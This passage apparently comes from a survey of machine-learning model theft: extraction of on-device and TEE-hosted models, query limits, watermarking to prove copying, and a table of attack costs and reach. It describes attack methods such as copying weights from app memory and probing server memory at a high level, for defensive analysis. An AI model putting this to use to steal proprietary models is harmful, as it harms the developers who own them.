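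A rough copy of a model can be enough to fool the original. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identified the public models from which developers had built 53 Android apps. The attackers made similar models, used them to design misleading inputs, and fooled 38 of the apps.

### Limits on a device the owner controls

Ren and colleagues point out that when a model runs on a phone, the developer can't use its own servers to limit queries. The app could count its own queries, but a thief can bypass the counter by calling the model directly.

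A TEE can enforce a limit more reliably. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest building a validity period or a maximum number of answers into the protected program, which shuts itself down when it reaches the limit. The count has to survive a restart, so it must be kept in a hardware counter that the owner can't reset.

The limit must also leave room for honest use. A camera that inspects one weld a second, day and night, needs about 31.5 million answers a year. At 100 queries per parameter, that is enough to copy a network with 315,000 parameters, and it is more than 250 times the number of queries that researchers used to recover HPNN's key from ResNet-18. A limit on this camera's queries would stop a thief from copying a large network exactly, but would prevent few other attacks. An app that identifies plants is easier to protect. Someone who uses it 20 times a day needs 7,300 answers a year,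 so a yearly limit of 10,000 would rarely affect an honest user. A thief could collect answers from several phones, but would have to buy or borrow them.

Restricting what the model returns can also hide useful information from legitimate users. A doctor, for example, may need to know how confident a diagnosis is, and a label alone doesn't provide that. A language model's provider can withhold little, because the text that customers pay for is also what a thief would use to train a copy.

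Developers may have more success proving that someone copied a model than preventing it. *THEMIS* describes a way to alter phone models so that they return prearranged outputs for specially marked inputs. Copies made by three kinds of extraction attack still returned enough of these outputs to identify their source. Marking a model reduced its accuracy very little when the researchers had plenty of suitable data, but without such data one model's accuracy fell from 88% to 75%. The developer must also be able to query the suspected copy, which a thief may keep private.

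### Cost and reach

The attacks differ widely in what they cost and in how much one success exposes.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Main cost | What one success exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model from an app's memory | Their own phone and standard tools | Some skill, then minutes per app | The weights in every copy of the app, and in other apps with the same model |
| Calling a model inside a running app | Their own phone and a working copy of the app | Some skill, then the cost of running the app | Use of the model, but not its weights |
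| Inferring weights from patterns in a TEE's memory | Control of the server's software | Expert work | A working copy of one model |
| Attaching a board to the memory | The server itself, and for some attacks its operating system | $50 to $1,000, and expert work | Possibly every model that brokers release to that processor |
| Black-box extraction | Permission to query the model | Thousands to billions of queries | A copy of one model, of varying quality |

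Attacks on disguised weights are cheap as well, given that Saini and colleagues needed about six minutes to recover one layer's secrets.

Separate keys for each device do little to limit the loss once a thief has the weights. Only someone who calls the model inside a running app still depends on a particular device, which the developer can cut off.

Equipment costs are too low to deter anyone with a serious interest in a commercial model. Sun and colleagues found that a company selling face recognition charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence, and estimated that developing such a model would cost about $770,000. The expertise required is a bigger obstacle, but it shrinks each time researchers publish a tool that automates the work. Some people may simply copy a licence instead of attacking the model. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used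 the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. Developers had shipped the licence files unprotected inside their apps, where anybody could copy them.
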